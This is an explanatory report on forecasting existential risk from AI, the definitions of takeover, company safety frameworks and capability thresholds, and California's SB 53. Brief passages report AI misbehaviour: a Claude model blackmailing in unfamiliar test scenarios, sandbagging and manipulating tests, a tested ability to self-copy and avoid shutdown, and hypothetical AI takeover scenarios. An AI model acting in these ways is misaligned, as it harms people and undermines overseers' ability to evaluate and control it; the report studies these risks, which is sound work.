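Some readers thought the superforecasters had not spent enough time on the arguments about AI. The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and identify evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which had 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Because the organisers chose people who strongly disagreed, the results show why such people differ and are not a poll of expert opinion.

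The main question for participants was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse counted as unrecoverable if, beginning before 2100, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or the population stayed below 1 million, for at least a million consecutive years. The world economy produced about $100 trillion in 2022, so it would have to shrink by about 99 per cent to meet the economic threshold.

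These numbers are exact, but the question is still hard to settle. If a judge in 2100 found 900,000 survivors, they would have to wait another million years to be sure of the answer. Until then they would have to forecast whether the population would recover, which is the kind of judgement the numbers were meant to replace. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, which survivors could settle with a population count.

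The final medians for the main question, and the medians for two other questions about harm, were:

| Harm caused by AI | Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Death of more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years | Before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| At least one of a wider set of severe harms | Next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

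Rosenberg and colleagues describe the groups' forecasts as closer together for the death of 60 per cent of humanity than for existential catastrophe. The ratio between the forecasts does fall, from about 167 to 32, but the gap widens from about 20 to 31 percentage points. The disagreement is still large on either measure, so it can't be mainly about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

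The wider set of harms included extinction, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. This question changed both the harm and the period, and the longer period probably explains much of the similarity between the groups' answers. The concerned participants expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the thousand years. A 30 per cent risk spread evenly over 1,000 years comes to less than 3 per cent by 2100. The two groups could therefore agree on the risk over the millennium and still disagree about how urgently to act this century.

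Discussion changed the forecasts little. The sceptics' median on the main question went from 0.10 per cent to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 per cent to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had said. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, which is fairly good evidence that misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed.

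They also agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. A better definition of advanced AI would have done little to narrow their disagreement. They differed on how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

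### The best early sign

The collaboration also aimed to find early signs, in the form of questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups' views closer together. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics tended to distrust long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. Concerned participants would be reassured if several more years of progress passed without one.

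The initial gap between a typical pair, one from each group, was 22.7 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce it to 21.48 points on average, a drop of about 5 per cent. The average weights each answer by how likely each participant thought it was, so an answer that would greatly change someone's view counts for little if that person thinks it very unlikely.

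This is discouraging for planners who hoped that a few years of evidence would settle the argument. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that this may be unavoidable, because people who expected a single question to resolve most of their disagreement would probably disagree less already. The questions that mattered most to the concerned participants were about alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. A warning sign chosen by one group might therefore not change the other group's mind.

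### Trying to ask about takeover

Many people who fear advanced AI mainly fear that it will take control, whether or not it kills everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants when, if ever, they would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To count, AI's power over people would have to match or exceed the power that people held over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

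The 405-year gap shows that the groups imagine very different futures, but it does not measure harm. People might choose to follow the advice of excellent AI advisers, and some participants would have called that a good outcome. It is also unclear how participants should answer if humans merge with AI. The Institute acknowledges that its definition of takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good.

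Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the main definition was too narrow. He estimated that it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. By default, he expected the economy to grow enormously after a takeover and the AI systems in power to keep some humans alive.

In one of Greenblatt's examples, AI systems seize the world by force and kill billions of people, but leave the rest alive with a tiny share of the resources. The economy never shrinks below $1 trillion and the population never falls below 1 million. In another, AI systems form a partnership with a powerful country and gradually gain control of it and then of much else, without having a reason to kill large numbers of people. They might also win legal rights and acquire most of the world's wealth through their own work. In a worse case, they keep humans alive to mistreat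 them. The definition would also miss a takeover in which AI systems killed all but a few hundred thousand people and later restored the population, because the collapse would not last a million years.

Greenblatt accepted that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful cases are, since everyone alive could still have a comfortable life. He counts them as existential catastrophes because humanity loses control of nearly all its future resources. Greaves predicted that replacing an evaluative description with a factual one would lead to this kind of disagreement about values.

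The Institute's researchers replied that they had first wanted something closer to Ord's definition. After interviewing experts, they could not find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and had even more trouble with the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Their concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The researchers agreed that a better question would have to address AI's control of resources and power, and said they would consider Greenblatt's suggestions for future studies.

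Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. He would also require that people had not intended these systems as their successors, or had but would regret it if they understood the result. This is closer to what people mean by takeover. But a judge would have to decide what AI systems could do and what people would regret, and it may be impossible to observe either. It would be even harder to put a date on a gradual loss of human influence.

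### How a 20 per cent belief becomes 5 per cent

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover by 2100 and, like Greenblatt, thinks a quarter of that risk meets the definition. Their forecast for AI takeover causing an existential catastrophe is then 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5 per cent. This forecast treats the other 15 percentage points the same as a future in which nothing goes wrong.

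Suppose one person puts the chance of AI takeover at 20 per cent and the chance that a takeover would end in extinction at 25 per cent. Someone else might put the chance of takeover at only 5 per cent but expect every takeover to end in extinction. Both forecast a 5 per cent chance of extinction from takeover, although the first thinks takeover is four times as likely. The first should be much more interested in preventing takeover, and the second might reasonably put more effort into helping people survive one.

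The same problem could make a policy look better than it is. Suppose a training method makes AI systems less likely to kill people after taking power but no less likely to take it. If it worked perfectly, the first forecaster's number would fall from 5 per cent to zero, while the chance of takeover would stay at 20 per cent. Saving billions of lives would be a huge improvement, but a planner who wanted humans to stay in control would have made no progress.

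Multiplying the published figures by four to correct them would be a mistake. It would raise the concerned group's 20 per cent to 80 per cent, and there is little reason to think they shared Greenblatt's view. Their median forecast for the death of more than 60 per cent of humanity was 32 per cent, which suggests that many of them expected a takeover to be extremely deadly. Greenblatt noticed this too. But at least one participant lowered their forecast partly by moving some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover, so the recorded risk fell even though that person may not have become less worried. The survey could have detected such a change by asking separately how likely a takeover was and how likely a takeover would be to kill nearly everyone.

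Some surveys put both outcomes into one question. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That would include most of Greenblatt's cases, but it lets each respondent decide what "severe" means. The median answer was 5 per cent for the question about future AI advances in general, and 10 per cent for the one about people's inability to control future AI. The second question covers a narrower set of causes, so its answer should have been no higher. Different respondents answered the two versions, but the result suggests that naming a cause made the outcome seem more likely.

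The Forecasting Research Institute now runs panels of experts and skilled forecasters on AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk. The "technology of the century" forecast from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel doesn't specify whether AI's effects are good or bad, so it can't be compared with the earlier forecasts of catastrophe.

### Should governments use these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on probabilities of existential risk from AI, however carefully forecasters word the question. They say a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a forecaster's number is not an explanation unless the forecaster can justify it.

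An insurer can justify an estimate by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers, but there is no comparable record for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that we can learn much about losing control of a superintelligence from the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid without having seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of smaller impacts and understand the physics, but there is no such theory for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, which varied widely in the tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower.

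A good record on other questions would not show which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1 per cent. That forecaster could exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the two forecast different sets of events, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better one was 95 per cent likely to have the higher score, even under a scoring rule that is relatively sensitive to this error. If they forecast the same events, they would need far fewer, but still many thousands.

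Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. That is plausible, but there is also some evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress. The tournament's superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to AI advances that later happened, compared with 24.6 per cent for the experts. This weakens the case for trusting the lower forecasts. It doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, since the sceptics in the later study expected powerful AI this century and still thought catastrophe unlikely.

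Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, argues that policymakers use forecasts anyway. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that congressional hearings on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but that people rarely state their starting belief. Publishing numbers lets others see where they differ. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, likewise hold that choosing between risks requires some quantification, though much in their review of 67 estimates supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Two estimates of the danger from laboratory research on influenza differed by more than seven orders of magnitude even though both used the same simple model. Beard and colleagues recommend questioning experts in more structured ways,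 and complain that researchers keep citing weak estimates when better ones exist.

Unreliable estimates also don't show that the risk is small. If nobody can say whether it is 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent, a government cannot justify ignoring it by picking the lower number. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how public debate handles extreme risks, argues that the bar for taking such a risk seriously should be low. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration went further, seeing no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying, because both were "too damn high". That is persuasive for precautions with few drawbacks. For precautions with large drawbacks, such as halting AI development, the difference between 1 per cent and 25 per cent could determine whether the benefits outweigh them, and Narayanan and Kapoor's demand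 for justification is hardest to avoid in these cases.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes that policymakers keep asking for the probability of a catastrophe but also ask how strong the evidence is for it and, separately, against it. Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three sides hidden. One visible side has a star and the other two are blank, so someone might estimate a one-in-three chance of rolling a star. But the true chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, depending on the hidden sides. The estimate alone doesn't show how much of the die is unseen.

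Lohn applies this to the collaboration's starting medians, rounded to 0.1 per cent for the sceptics and 25 per cent for the concerned group. Let C be the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and N the strength of the evidence against it. The remainder, 1 − C − N, represents ignorance, and the probability of catastrophe is C / (C + N). Both groups could have the same C of 0.0005. If the sceptics' N were 0.4995, their probability would be 0.0005 / 0.5, or 0.1 per cent. If the concerned group's N were 0.0015, their probability would be 0.0005 / 0.002, or 25 per cent. The 250-fold gap would then come entirely from how much evidence each group thought it had against catastrophe.

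Lohn does not think this is what happened, since the groups' stated reasons suggest they also differed about the evidence for catastrophe. Nobody asked them the extra questions, and experts may be no better at rating evidence than at estimating probabilities. But the answers could help a government decide what to do next. If the disagreement comes mostly from ignorance, the government can fund research, but if the experts disagree about strong evidence, they need to examine it together.

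The extra questions would still depend on a clear statement of the harm. Lohn's own brief first describes the 25 per cent correctly, as a forecast of existential catastrophe, but later calls it the probability of "AI-induced extinction". That term leaves out collapse, which the participants were also forecasting.

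## Turning a named threat into tests and triggers

A company about to release a model can't wait for forecasters to agree on the probability of catastrophe, so the leading AI companies plan around specific harms. They name a harm, describe how it could happen, and identify the ability that would make it feasible. They then design a test of that ability, set a capability threshold (the level at which they have said they will strengthen their safeguards), and commit to an action. They publish the result as a safety framework, which some laws now require.

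Chin describes the early links in the causal chain for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The hazard is a model that could help someone make such a weapon, the event is the weapon's release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Nobody can safely test for the release or its consequences, so companies test for the hazard. If they are wrong about how the hazard leads to harm, they may measure an ability that matters little.

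### The chain in three company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying the framework's categories in August 2026. Google DeepMind moved to version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026.

| Link | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
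|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Existential threats or global destabilisation | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Threats that need the strictest mitigation |
| Pathway | Threat models in regular Risk Reports | Risk scenarios and threat models | Systematic identification of risks |
| Ability and threshold | Two levels for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI, one for automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels | Tracked Capability Levels, then Critical Capability Levels |
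| Test | No fixed tests; evidence and argument | Evaluations and expert assessments | Early-warning evaluations and wider analysis |
| Action | Its own planned safeguards, plus stricter recommendations for the industry | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Proportionate mitigation at the tracked level, the strictest at the critical level |

The companies differ most at the two ends of the chain. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and gives no general number. It covers laws that do set numbers, such as California's SB 53, in separate documents. One of its thresholds is more definite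 and applies to new kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. COVID-19 killed millions of people, so on deaths alone that bar is roughly a thousand times higher than OpenAI's.

Google DeepMind (2025) says its critical levels identify "the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". Describing the levels by the response they call for helps its staff set priorities, but an outsider can't use that description to work out how many deaths would make a threat critical.

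The frameworks are more alike in the middle of the chain. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to state its threat models and explain how they fit with its models' abilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also commits the company to developing risk scenarios and threat models. OpenAI then sorts abilities by how they affect pathways to severe harm. A model at the High level could amplify existing pathways, while one at the Critical level could open new ones.

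That distinction can change what a government should do. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten more of RAND's crisis exercises, in which 119 participants dealt with a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The participants' advice depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer", a distinction close to OpenAI's line between High and Critical. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be useful in either case.

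The last link, the promise, has the loosest wording. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, calls the standard for High safeguards "super vague" because it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company's new Tracked Capability Levels add an earlier step, triggering proportionate assessment and mitigation once a risk is significant but not yet critical. The same revision raised the security standard for misuse risks by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

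Anthropic's promise has changed the most. Its original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. GovAI credits the rewrite with honesty about the company's constraints, but warns that others could use it to weaken their own commitments.

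All 12 companies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had provisions on accountability, but only eight had conditions for halting development.

### From an ability to a risk

A capability threshold covers only part of what makes a threat dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing from the Federation of American Scientists, treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is who might act, why, and with what abilities. Vulnerability is where technical systems, institutions or people are open to failure or misuse. Consequence is the scale, duration and spread of the resulting harm.

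In the briefing's example, AI makes cyberattacks faster and cheaper at several stages, from reconnaissance to writing the code that exploits a flaw. That increases the threat, because people who already wanted to attack can now do more. The damage still depends on how many flaws they find, how easily they can deceive staff, and whether one failure spreads to other systems. If defenders use the same AI to repair their software first, it could even reduce the risk.

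A company's safeguards also stand between a model's abilities and harm, and they can fail without any change in the model. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an 11-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. A test of the model's biological knowledge would have given the same result with the filters on or off. The contractors may all have been harmless, in which case the gap did no damage, but no capability test could establish whether they were.

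The arithmetic is simple once someone supplies the inputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people attempt a type of attack ten times a year, each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and each success kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 10 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 100 deaths a year. If AI raises the chance of success to 3 per cent, the expected toll rises to 300, so AI adds 200 expected deaths a year.

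| Change to the example | Extra expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Safeguards deny AI help to nine attempts in ten | 20 |
| AI also doubles the number of attempts to 20 | 500 |
| One success in 100 kills 1 million people instead of 1,000 | About 2,200 |

The model's ability is the same in all four rows, but the extra toll varies by a factor of more than 100 because attackers' access, their numbers and the worst outcomes differ. A company does not learn any of these three things by testing its model.

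Nobody can measure any of these inputs well. Attackers hide their attempts, and past attempts are a poor guide if AI encourages people who would never have tried. The average number of deaths depends heavily on rare disasters, so a long record of small attacks could be very misleading. The effect of AI on the chance of success looks like the easiest input to study, since researchers can give some people AI and others none and see who does better. But successes are rare in the example, and detecting a rise from 1 per cent to 3 per cent would take about 760 people in each group. (That is for the usual standard, an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect at the 5 per cent significance level.)

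### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports one such experiment, run in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices either to work with AI models from mid-2025 or to rely on the internet, then had them attempt a core set of laboratory tasks. This is much closer to the real concern than a written exam, because a model may contain a great deal of knowledge that a beginner can't turn into working results at the bench.

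About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the whole set, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet group, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

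So the trial counts against the idea that models of that period could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. If AI had enabled a quarter of its group to finish, the result would almost certainly have been different, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Fewer than ten people completed everything, so the data are compatible with AI lowering the completion rate by about ten percentage points or raising it by about seven, which would double it. In the invented example, doubling the chance of success would mean 100 extra deaths a year.

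The trial also has little bearing on trained scientists, well-funded teams, or models released since. The models tested were already more than six months old when Hong and colleagues published, an unavoidable delay when people have to learn laboratory work. Companies decide on a release in much less time, so they rely on faster and less direct evidence.

### Where Anthropic put its models

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it could "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. A well-resourced team could then use the model in place of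 one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the report of test results released with the model in September, places Opus 5.5 above the first threshold and below the second. Anthropic based this largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic had held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", according to that model's *System Card* (2026), and had found the decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than those on previous models.

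In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 as well. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the evidence, which came partly from teams of experts who used the model on demanding projects in two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

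Those results suggest a large and growing benefit. But no team's report had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made subtle, pervasive errors of judgement, such as citing research that was only superficially relevant or overestimating the originality of minor variations. Since CB-2 requires a model to be able to replace a leading specialist, these errors are a good reason not to classify the model as CB-2.

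Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI releases in detail, agrees with the decision but doubts the method. The scores rise a little with each model, and each time Anthropic finds that they aren't high enough, without having stated a threshold. Mowshowitz expects a step change at some point, when someone works out how to get around the ways these models fail, and writes, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

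A steady rise in a model's average score can hide a much larger rise in the chance that a team completes a project. In an invented example, a project has five independent steps, and failure at any one ruins the whole. With a model's help, a team has a 90 per cent chance of success at four steps and a 10 per cent chance at the fifth, so it finishes about 7 per cent of the time. If a later model or a clever user raises the fifth step to 90 per cent, the average across the steps rises from 74 to 90 per cent, but the chance of finishing rises to 59 per cent. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 as strong at reviewing literature and at computation but poor at judging novelty, which resembles this example, with judgement as the weak step.

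Anthropic has already taken some of the action it plans for a model that reaches CB-2, so less depends on the decision about whether a model has reached it. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider range of uses, and it has already released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it introduced for an earlier model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that, of the November models, the public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity must apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. The decision matters more for what Anthropic recommends to the industry at CB-2, which includes security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model.

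### How a measured target goes wrong

A company can distort its tests in either direction. It wants high scores on tests of good behaviour, and can get them by training a model on close imitations of those tests. The Claude model trained this way almost never blackmailed anyone in the standard scenarios but misbehaved in unfamiliar ones. Low scores are more convenient on tests of dangerous ability, because they mean fewer restrictions.

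A model can score too low even if nobody cheats, because testers have to work to draw out its best performance, which they call elicitation. A hurried tester will underestimate the model. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. METR found provisions on elicitation in only seven of the policies it compared. A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and has made it a research priority, and Anthropic's policy accounts for the possibility that AI will increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

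Sarma and colleagues add that benchmarks become less reliable as test questions leak into training data and developers optimise for them. They recommend tests that change every month or are generated by a program for each run, as well as private question sets under strict access controls. They also want organisations outside the AI companies to do this work. Outside testing would help with leaks but can still miss an ability that better elicitation would reveal.

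Thresholds can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that until May 2026, Anthropic's description of CB-2 focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists from beginning to end. Anthropic called this a clarification, meant to match more closely the threat it was worried about. It then judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but wrote that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the older wording, that finding might well have put Mythos 5 over the threshold.

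The threshold for automated AI research has an even longer history of revision. In 2023 Anthropic watched for AI that could copy itself and survive on its own, and planned to raise its safety standards automatically if a model could. A year later it decided that this ability did not justify stronger safeguards at the level first considered, so it demoted the ability to a "checkpoint" for further testing. It also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it split in two in March 2025, rewrote in February 2026, and revised again in April and July.

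In the current version, a model can reach the threshold in two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Doubling the rate of progress is demanding. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement in the effective scale of training, doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would probably speed up progress by less than that.

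Anthropic's July revision settled a question that mattered a great deal for its own case. Under the revision, the threshold is not met if progress holds steady only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere, even though progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress may just stay steady. That reason is coherent, but the timing was awkward. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports METR's view that Anthropic may plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the change took effect. METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of double. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

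On 9 November Anthropic published its view that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The next day it stated in a filing to American regulators that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going. Mowshowitz disagreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three.

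The November decision is evidence against the most cynical reading of the revisions, that Anthropic would keep moving the line to avoid ever crossing it. The decision also means that Anthropic must obtain an outside review whenever a Risk Report on such models has significant redactions, and it has planned extensive logging of its internal AI development, research on security and systematic tests of its models' alignment. But outsiders can't check the decision properly, because the forecasts behind it are partly secret. The plans also don't include the pause that the 2023 policy would have required if safeguards were not ready.

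Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models three weeks later. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the halt on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company's policy lets it pause whenever it thinks fit, so this was a choice and not the automatic result of a threshold. A voluntary pause may be just as effective while it lasts, but nobody could have planned around this one in advance.

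### When judgement replaces measurement

The earliest version of Anthropic's policy relied on tests chosen in advance. Since October 2024 the company has instead used whatever evidence it has to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. By February 2026 it had conceded that ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Mowshowitz calls the decisions "a function of vibes", though usually good ones.

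Anthropic argues in its defence that fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It also records every revision of the policy in a public changelog, and for several versions it has published a copy with the changes marked, which helps outsiders follow them. The defence is persuasive about tests but weaker about thresholds, since a company could change its tests freely and still say in advance what result would count as crossing a threshold.

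Judgement can also err on the side of caution. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on experts' opinions. A rule that required a definite test score might have let the model through.

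Competition also puts pressure on judgement. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk. Under its April 2025 framework, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, one company's threshold for acting would depend partly on how careless another company is.

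### Triggers for governments

A trigger is an observation that a plan names in advance as the signal for a particular action. A company's threshold is a trigger when the company says what it will do if it is reached, and governments can have their own triggers. Two examples are Sarma and colleagues' signals for rethinking long timelines: AI completing multiweek software projects unaided, and the automation of more than half of AI research.

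When setting security measures, Sarma and colleagues would consider whether a new ability changes the balance between attackers and defenders. They think governments should fund innovation continuously, whatever one believes about timelines. If change is fast, annual reviews will be too slow, so Sarma and colleagues want monitoring more like that used in quantitative finance, with several imperfect indicators updated constantly.

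FAS similarly recommends that governments track how fast AI spreads, how long it can work unaided, how much it contributes to research, and whether new abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses are emerging. It would tie each indicator to a decision point. The briefing also suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether they expect that evidence in time to act.

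RAND's two proposals only partly meet that standard. The one about software is based on something METR can measure, but it needs a test suite, a required success rate and a number of hours. The other's threshold, "more than half of AI research", could mean half of the tasks, half of the working hours or half of the progress, and these could pass 50 per cent years apart. The company doing the research would have to supply the figures. The action attached to both proposals is to reconsider assumptions, which an agency could do without changing anything.

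A trigger also has to fire well before the danger arrives. Anthropic warns that much of its evidence on the pace of research comes from lagging indicators, because a faster trend shows up in test results only after the research behind it is finished. Suppose a government needs six months to build new safeguards and wants them in place by the time AI can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as it recently has, it will double about 1.7 times in six months, growing by a factor of roughly 3.2. The trigger therefore has to be set at 160 ÷ 3.2, or about 50 hours. With the older doubling time of seven months, it could be set at about 88 hours.

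Anthropic's first policy required a margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer in training computation between the models the company had tested and the next threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because it could not predict well enough how much margin it needed. The company acknowledges in its current policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements might be sensible. Google DeepMind has done roughly this with its tracked levels. An early trigger will sometimes fire for a danger that never arrives, so it makes sense to attach actions that are easy to reverse, such as extra testing or restricted access, and to keep more burdensome ones for a later signal.

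## Writing measurable harm and compute thresholds into law

A company can revise its own thresholds whenever it likes, as Anthropic has done several times, but a statute is harder to change, and a court may have to interpret its wording. American legislators have dealt with this by setting numerical thresholds for both the harm and the computing power used to train a model, while European legislators set a number only for computing power and defined the harm in words.

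### California's SB 53, clause by clause

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. SB 53 specifies a number of casualties but requires much less of companies. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls it "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release a model.

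The codified text, which CounselStack reproduces, defines its central term, "catastrophic risk", as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. That work includes developing, storing, using and deploying the model, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk before anyone outside the company has access to it.

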